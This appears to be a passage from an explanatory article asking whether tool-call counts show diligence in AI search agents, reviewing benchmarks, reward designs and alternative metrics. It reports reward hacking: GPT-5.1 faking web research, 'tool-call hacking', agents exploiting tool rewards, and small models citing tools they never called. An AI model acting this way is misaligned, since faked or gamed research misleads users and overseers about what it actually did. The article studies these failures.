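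The experiment started from an already trained 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 and compared further training on this reward with further training on the ordinary one. The over-search rate (the share of searches that were needless) fell slightly, from 21.10% to 19.89%, while the under-search rate (the share of steps without a search that needed one) fell much more, from 42.04% to 34.71%. Average exact match over seven benchmarks rose from 30.9% to 34.4%.

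A model can be confident in a query's wording without being confident that the search is necessary. In one case, the trained agent was asked which country the football club Sul América Esporte Clube is in. It copied the question into its query almost word for word, with a confidence of 0.99, and correctly answered Brazil. A model can be just as confident when it copies a question it could answer from memory.

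The method also depends on the model already being able to search. When Wu and colleagues used the confidence reward from the start of training, the model did not learn to search effectively.

### Judging each search

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks directly whether each search was needed. The agent writes its reasoning in separate steps, some of which include a search. For each search step, the program has the same model answer the query as a standalone question, without search results. GPT-4.1 mini then compares this answer with the conclusion the agent reached after searching, and the search counts as unnecessary if the two mean the same thing. For each step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks the reasoning and conclusion, and any error counts as under-searching.

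A correct answer in the right format earns 1, plus 0.4 times the share of good steps. An attempt with four good steps earns 1.4, while one with needless searches in two of its four steps earns 1.2. A wrong answer earns at most 0.2, for its format, so searching efficiently earns nothing extra when the answer is wrong.

Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with and without the step bonus. With the bonus, the over-search rate fell from 5.2% to 2.3%, the under-search rate fell from 43.3% to 32.6%, and accuracy rose from 61.2% to 67.2%. Accuracy was measured by cover exact match, which accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. The paper's headline result is a larger fall in the over-search rate, from over 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% comes from earlier work.

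They also rewarded the two kinds of good step separately, using a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Step bonus for avoiding | Accuracy | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Over-searching only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Under-searching only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Discouraging only over-searching made the agent more likely to skip searches it needed and did not improve accuracy. Most of the accuracy gain came from discouraging under-searching. Because the same judge models scored the steps in training and in testing, part of the improvement in the over-searching and under-searching rates may come from the agent learning to score well with those models.

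The check for over-searching also misses some repeated searches. If an agent searches again for a fact it has already found but does not know from memory, it can't answer the standalone query, so the check counts the repeated search as necessary. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent trained with *HiPRAG* asks whether two universities are public, reaches the right conclusion and then sends exactly the same query again.

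Sun and colleagues report much lower accuracy for *HiPRAG* in their own comparison, with an average exact match of 35.9% for the larger model and 7.9% for one of the smaller ones. Exact match counts an answer with extra words as wrong, but *HiPRAG*'s training allowed extra words. The lower scores therefore probably reflect answer length as well as search quality.

### Perceived need and true need

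In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether models without such training call tools at the right times. They ran seven models with no tool, with a required tool call, and with the freedom to choose whether to call the tool. Three of the six tasks involve web search: describing things mentioned in real chat logs, answering factual questions from real users, and answering short-answer questions from a tool-use benchmark. The other three use a calculator.

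A model truly needs a tool on a question if it does poorly without one. To measure perceived need, the researchers asked the model whether it knew the answer or needed help, without mentioning a tool. They then compared both with what the model did when it could choose. The table shows average factual accuracy on the description task, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | No search | Required search | Free choice | Share searched by choice | Better result per question |
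|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |

Llama always searched, and Mistral never did, although searching would have helped it considerably. gpt-oss-120b estimated its need to search fairly well but often failed to search when searching would have helped. GPT-5.5 sometimes overestimated its need and sometimes underestimated it. The last column uses the better of two results for each question, chosen after the fact, so it includes some luck and overstates what perfect decisions could achieve.

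Requiring gpt-oss-120b to search improved 44% of the 350 descriptions for which it needed help, but made 32% of the other 150 worse. Searching may not explain all of this difference, because low scores have more room to rise than high ones and less room to fall. But one case shows how a search can do harm. Asked about "Sky Blue", the model described the color accurately from memory. After a search returned pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, it wrote about football clubs instead, and its score fell from 1 to 0.58.

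### Telling models to call less

In the same study, the prompt stated a total budget and a price per call. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they regularly exceeded the number they could afford. Gemma 3 27B and a Qwen3 model often did so even when each call cost more than $50. When the prompt only implied the limit, no model kept to it.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested plainer instructions on six models. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 types of task, most of which involve arithmetic, code, schedules or ciphers. Only two types require searching a collection of documents, one in a single step and the other in a chain of three. Two more involve looking up historical years or the rules of games. Each type includes easy tasks that most models can do without tools and hard ones that they almost never can.

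They also trained a probe to predict, from a model's internal activity before it writes anything, whether it will need a tool. The program then starts the model's response with a sentence saying that it does or doesn't need one, based on the probe's result, and the model continues from there. The table compares this method with three instructions on the single-step tasks, averaged over the six models. All changes are relative to a prompt with no special instruction.

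| Method | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy | Change in accuracy on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use tools "only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 points | −1.9 points |
| Tools are "expensive, use sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 points | −11.1 points |
| "Do not use any tools" | −0.71 | −28.7 points | −41.4 points |
| Probe | −0.48 | −1.7 points | −0.8 points |

The mild instruction changed almost nothing. The instruction to use tools sparingly cut about as many calls as the probe did, but accuracy fell five times as much because models also skipped necessary calls. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool didn't reliably fix this. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B described the calls it would make but almost never made one, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

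The probe cut tool calls by an average of about 38%, calculated from the paper's call totals, and the reduction ranged from 21% to 52% across the models. The abstract reports a 48% reduction, but the 0.48 in the results is the number of calls saved per task, and models normally made more than one call per task. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.7 points, but the change varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.2.

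### Instructions and probes in search tasks

Sun, Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on six sets of search questions. The table shows the results for four of them, with 250 questions each. Each cell gives accuracy, then searches per question.

| Benchmark | No special instruction | "Use sparingly" | "Tool use is mandatory" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.8%, 1.05 | 42.0%, 1.41 | 44.8%, 1.01 | 42.0%, 0.99 |
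| HotpotQA | 26.0%, 3.21 | 24.8%, 1.81 | 26.0%, 1.47 | 28.8%, 1.62 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.4%, 2.68 | 34.8%, 1.91 | 36.0%, 1.25 | 39.2%, 1.19 |
| MuSiQue | 19.6%, 3.32 | 12.8%, 1.66 | 20.4%, 1.45 | 20.4%, 1.72 |

Some instructions had the opposite of the expected effect. On Natural Questions, the model searched more when told to search sparingly. On the three multi-hop benchmarks, telling it that tool use was mandatory cut its searches by more than half, with almost no change in accuracy. Perhaps the model stopped after one or two searches because those were enough to satisfy the instruction.

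The probe also cut searches by about half on those benchmarks, but its advantage over the "mandatory" instruction is at most 3.2 points, which could easily be due to chance with 250 questions. The results also somewhat favor the probe, because the researchers show its best setting for each benchmark.

The probes were worse at detecting whether a task needed a tool on these search questions than on When2Tool. They gave a higher score to a task that needs a tool than to one that doesn't 89% to 96% of the time on When2Tool, but only 64% to 84% of the time on the search questions, even after training on questions from the same benchmark. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When2Tool's tasks are probably easier to tell apart because the easy ones, such as naming the capital of France, are very different from the hard ones, such as answering questions about invented organizations.

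Estimating when a model needs to search can also make it search more. *To Call or Not to Call* trained a similar estimator and let it decide when to search. On the description task, the share of questions for which gpt-oss-120b searched rose from 30% to 72%, and its score rose from 0.72 to 0.76. Mistral's share rose from 0% to 73%, and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.79.

The researchers had less success predicting whether a search would help. That depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it, and both are unknown beforehand. The enforced stopping rule avoids part of this problem because it is applied only after the results come back.

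## Is a high call count a sign of diligence?

A high call count is weak evidence of diligence, because useless calls raise it as much as useful ones. Some questions need only one search, so a low count is equally weak evidence of carelessness. A count of zero is more informative, because an agent that made no calls cannot have looked anything up.

An agent is diligent if it seeks the evidence a question needs, checks that evidence and uses it in its answer. A diligent agent can still fail to answer correctly if the retriever never returns the right document.

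### How the count rises without diligence

An agent can search far more without finding much more. *RAVine* (Xu, Long et al., 2025) tested agents on 84 questions from Bing's search logs, most of which require information from several pages. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-8B averaged 9.3 turns per question with a 32,000-token context window and 113.3 with a 128,000-token window. The share of relevant pages it retrieved rose only from 5.9% to 6.3%. Its estimated cost rose 42-fold, and it still finished a report on only about a quarter of the questions.

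An agent can also make many searches about an early guess, as GLM 5.1 did in Liu and Zhu's state-bird task, or find evidence and then not use it, as in the question about Gualeguaychú.

Checking is hard to recognize from a log. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave models a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values, and tested a detector that counted any repeated calculation as a check. A human reviewer agreed with the detector on 67 of 81 runs. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the detector had counted a repeat that wasn't a real check, such as one from a model stuck in a loop. Most runs contained no checking, so chance alone would produce much of the agreement, and Cohen's κ (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect) was only 0.29. Two other annotators agreed with each other no better, so people find checking hard to identify too.

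Repeating a call is sometimes the right check. In a second task, the models looked up molecular energies that they could not calculate themselves, and each lookup had a 15% chance of returning a wrong value. Repeating a lookup would probably have exposed most of the errors, but the models did this after only 2 of 718 faulty lookups. In 702 cases, Adeniji and colleagues could tell whether the models went on to use the wrong value, and in 681 of those they did.

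### Calling a tool and using its result

A model that never calls a needed tool and a model that ignores the result can give the same wrong answer. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these failures with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of the tasks, the model needs a tool, such as a share-price lookup. The tool returns a made-up value that contradicts what the model probably remembers, so the answer shows whether the model used that value. The other 250 tasks come with the same tools but need none.

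These are the results for four of the 19 models:

| Model | Skipped a needed tool | Called it but ignored the result | Used it correctly | Called a tool when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.80% | 1.74% | 86.33% | 0.81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.57% | 2.02% | 79.00% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.23% | 11.17% | 62.58% | 77.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.64% | 30.43% | 47.32% | 98.39% |

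Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on about 76% of the tasks that needed one and 78% of those that didn't, so whether it called a tool was almost unrelated to whether the task needed one. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-8B skipped needed tools about equally often, but Llama-3.1-8B ignored the tool's result 15 times as often.

The figures imply that Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on about 84% of all 1,000 tasks and Llama-3.1-70B on about 76%. No other model exceeded 67%. Ranking the models by how often they called tools would therefore put the two Llama models first, although they came last for using tools correctly.

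Soni also reports that Llama-3.1-70B got 8.91% of the no-tool tasks right, compared with 98.00% for Qwen2.5-72B. But the scoring rejects any answer to these tasks that follows a tool call, so the gap mostly reflects how often each model called a tool and doesn't show that Llama's answers were false. Ignoring a tool's result can also be reasonable when it contradicts what the model learned in training, but the benchmark gives no credit for this. Each task allows only one round of tool use, so the results don't show how these models behave in a long search.

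### What the count is good for

A program can read the call count from a log without a reference answer, a list of needed documents or a judge model. Better measures take much more work. For *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built TAE-Bench, a set of 191 tasks with documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. People had to work through every task and list the facts and intermediate results that a solution might need, for a total of 11,846 items. The benchmark cost about $12,000 to build and run.

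A call count of zero in the log also exposes answers that only look researched. Soni left two small models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, out of the main ranking because they never successfully called a tool when they needed one. In several cases, they still named a tool as their source and gave plausible figures. For mistral-7b, the program may have failed to recognize some attempted calls. Either way, a reader of such an answer would wrongly believe that the model had looked something up.

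If the agent and the tasks stay the same, a change in the call count can also be a sign that something else has changed. In the chemistry test by Adeniji and colleagues, the server failed to recognize many of gpt-oss-20b's tool calls and returned them as plain text, which ended the run. With reliable tools, the model was right on 52% of runs if those interrupted runs count as failures, and on 97% if they are excluded. Someone who ran the same tasks every week would probably notice a drop in calls before anyone graded the answers. They would still have to find the cause, but they could start by checking the tool calls.

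More calls can also reflect diligence. Lin and colleagues describe a question that asked for the United Nations figure on the share of parliamentary seats held by women in Northern Africa. With several queries at once, their agent found figures from different sources, chose the official UN report and answered correctly. With one query at a time, it relied on an unofficial database and got the answer wrong. The extra queries helped because the agent compared their results.

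### The wording of the prompt

The same model can make many more or fewer calls depending on the wording of the task. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave open models the same questions in five wordings, none of which mentioned tools. The questions were about molecules, graphs, music notation, financial tables and mathematics. The tools were programs that calculated or looked up values, so the tasks were not document search.

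On the graph questions, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in nearly every run under one prompt wording and in fewer than a third under another. Qwen2.5-72B called one in at most 3% of runs when the prompt asked for the answer alone, and in at least 61% under the other wordings. The call format also affects how often models call tools. On the molecule questions, three models called a tool in every run when they used their built-in call format, but not in every run when they had to write calls as plain text.

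These changes can reverse which of two models scores higher. In 4 of the 15 pairs of models on the molecule questions, one model led by more than five points under one wording and trailed by more than five under another. No pair reversed like this when the models had no tools.

Calling the tool mattered so much on the molecule questions because the tool returned the answer itself, and models that called it were right at least 97% of the time. On the table and mathematics questions, where models had to combine the returned values, changes in call frequency accounted for less than a tenth of the wording's effect on comparisons between models. Document search is more like the table questions, because an agent has to interpret and combine what it finds. Wording may well change how often search agents call their tools, but these results don't show by how much, or whether the agents' answers would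 get worse.

### Training for tool calls

A measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Training experiments show this for tool calls, though most of them use tools other than search.

*One Policy Is Enough (2026)* trained a model to use chemistry tools with a reward for making the necessary calls and no penalty for extra ones. The model averaged 18.33 calls per question when it needed only 3.15, and about half of its calls were repeats. It made 98% of the necessary calls, but in 97% of runs it used up its budget without answering. Rewards that also accounted for unnecessary calls brought the average to within 0.1 of the number needed.

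Even a small bonus for using a tool can change a model's behavior. In *Diversity Over Frequency (2026)*, which studies tools for examining images, a bonus raised the share of runs with a tool call from about 20% to 100%. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn? (2026)* gave a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a tool for zooming in on images. The tool then corrected more wrong answers but also turned more right answers wrong.

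Rewarding a low count can fail just as badly. *S1-VL (2026)*, another image-reasoning project, initially gave a perfect tool score to a run with no calls, and the model stopped calling tools. The revised reward gave full marks for one call, none for zero and progressively fewer for two or more. This prevented the collapse, but it assumes that one call is the right number.

*OpenReward (2025)* trained a model to use tools when judging long answers. Without a reward for choosing the right tool, the model avoided tools and guessed, which the paper calls "lazy searching". When the model could get the tool reward even if its judgment was wrong, it learned to exploit the reward. Giving the tool reward only for correct judgments avoided both problems.

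In a passage that Jayjader reposted on a forum, OpenAI describes a training bug that rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web tool. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI found that this accounted for most of the model's deceptive behavior after release. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates the finding to December 2025. A count of web calls would have included these calculations as research.

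*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem, "tool-call hacking", in agents that can choose among several search tools. The agent earns its reward with well-formed calls and right answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. As evidence, the paper shows that an existing agent, DeepResearcher, used a narrower range of tools as training went on. This narrowing could also mean that the agent had learned which tools worked best. A more direct test, which follows from the paper's definition, is to change the retrieved text and see whether the answer changes.

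### Citations and product choice

People may also reward the appearance of research. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from users who asked a question and compared answers from two models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it.

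Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. In this kind of model, increasing a feature by one unit on the study's scale multiplies the odds of winning by *e*^β, where β is the coefficient, so the odds rise by about 34% for supporting citations and 31% for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

Users preferred answers with more citations, even when the citations didn't support the claims. This is a correlation, and answers with many citations may differ in other ways that users like, such as being longer. Some "irrelevant" citations came close to supporting the claim, so users could easily have missed the difference. Citations also weren't the only factor, since reasoning models generally did better than other models while citing fewer sources than comparable models.

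*Cited but Not Verified (2026)* tested 14 models that write research reports and found that deeper searching made cited claims less accurate, even though the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Readers who only glance at the citations could miss this fall in quality.

Miroyan and colleagues studied citations, so none of this shows that people choose products by their call counts. They plausibly would, though, especially if a product displays its searches as it works. Developers who train on users' votes might then produce agents that search more for show. The same could happen if a grader rewards long logs, or rewards "verification" that a detector identifies by repeated calls.

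Choosing the agent that makes more calls could waste resources. On the 43 TAE-Bench tasks that require working out a strategy, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28, but GPT-6 Astra averaged 26.2 calls and 0.93 million tokens per task, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro averaged 62.4 calls and 4.85 million tokens.

### Better measures

Liu, Tan and colleagues measure the share of a run's calls that contribute something, which they call the Effective Interaction Rate (EIR). If a run makes *T* calls and *U* are effective, its EIR is *U*/*T*. A call is effective if it is the first to establish a fact or result on the task's list, or if its output helps a later call do so. Errors, repeats and calls that add nothing count only toward *T*, and submitting the answer counts toward neither. A model's EIR is the average over the tasks it solved.

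The list can leave out useful exploration, and finding a fact doesn't prove that the agent used it. EIR is also a weak indicator of how many tasks a model solves. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest EIR on the strategy tasks, 60.6%, but solved 22 of the 43, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 28 with an EIR of 33.9%.

Xu and colleagues measure what each search adds. If a question has *N* relevant documents and search *t* retrieves *n*ₜ of them for the first time, the gain from that search is *n*ₜ/*N*. The search gain for a run with *T* searches is the average, (1/*T*)Σ*n*ₜ/*N*. Because Σ*n*ₜ/*N* is the share of relevant documents found in the whole run, search gain equals evidence recall divided by the number of searches.

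Citation precision measures whether the answer credits the right sources. Xu and colleagues divide the answer into passages that each end in one or more citations. A passage's citation precision is the fraction of its cited pages that are sources for the facts it contains, and the answer's score is the average over its passages. No model in their main results scored above 16.5%. They also found that models often relied on internal knowledge for facts in their reports, and a reader can't trace those facts to a source.

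### Two runs compared

In this invented example, two agents answer the question "Who won the Pritzker Prize first, the architect of the Sydney Opera House or the architect of the Guggenheim Museum Bilbao?" The question needs four documents, two to identify the architects and two to date their awards. Both agents correctly answer Frank Gehry, who won in 1989, while Jørn Utzon won in 2003.

| Run | Searches | What the agent looks for | Needed documents found for the first time |
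|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Architect of the Sydney Opera House | 1 |
| A | 2 | Utzon's Pritzker Prize | 1 |
| A | 3 | Architect of the Guggenheim Museum Bilbao | 1 |
| A | 4 | Gehry's Pritzker Prize | 1 |
| B | 1 | Gehry's Pritzker Prize | 1 |
| B | 2–5 | The same thing in other words | 0 |
| B | 6 | Architect of the Guggenheim Museum Bilbao | 1 |
| B | 7–11 | Articles on Gehry's early fame | 0 |
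| B | 12 | Architect of the Sydney Opera House | 1 |

Agent B starts with a guess and mostly looks for evidence to support it. It never finds out when Utzon won, so its answer depends partly on memory or luck. Agent A cites the four documents it needed, while Agent B writes a single passage about Gehry and cites five pages, only two of which are sources for that passage.

| Measure | Run A, 4 calls | Run B, 12 calls |
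|---|---|---|
| Effective Interaction Rate | 4/4 = 100% | 3/12 = 25% |
| Evidence recall | 4/4 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Search gain | 100%/4 = 25% | 75%/12 = 6.25% |
| Citation precision | 4/4 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% |

Run A is better on every measure, but the measures won't always agree. Suppose a third agent searches only for the architect of the Sydney Opera House and guesses the rest correctly. Its EIR is 1/1 = 100% and its search gain is 25%/1 = 25%, the same as in run A. You can see how little it found only from its evidence recall, which is 25%.

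Checking can also lower an agent's scores on these measures. If agent A made four more searches to confirm each fact in a second source, its EIR would fall to 50% and its search gain to 12.5%, while its evidence recall and citation precision would stay at 100%. The extra searches would be wasteful for a trivia question and sensible for a medical one, but all four scores would be the same in both cases. To find out whether an agent checks its evidence, researchers have to plant an error, as Adeniji and colleagues did, and see whether the agent catches it.

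### What to report with a call count

Anyone who publishes a call count should first say what counts as a call, and then report:

- **Question difficulty.** A harder set of questions can raise the count without any change in the agent. Counts for several agents should come from the same questions, with results for each agent separately to avoid Simpson's paradox.
- **Retriever.** A better retriever can lower the count while raising accuracy. The number of documents per search and the amount of text shown from each also matter.
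- **Budget.** The report should give the limit on calls, time and text, and the share of runs that reached it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also recommend reporting rejected and repeated calls.
- **Effort setting.** Raising reasoning effort can multiply the count. The exact prompt and the format for tool calls belong here too, ideally with results for several wordings.
- **Outcome.** Accuracy and abstention should appear next to the count, with separate counts for right answers, wrong answers and runs that never finished. The share of questions with no calls is also useful. A cost measure such as Tokens Per Correctness shows what the extra searches cost. Repeated runs help as well: when Adeniji and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b twice on the same 432 questions under identical conditions, 8% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.
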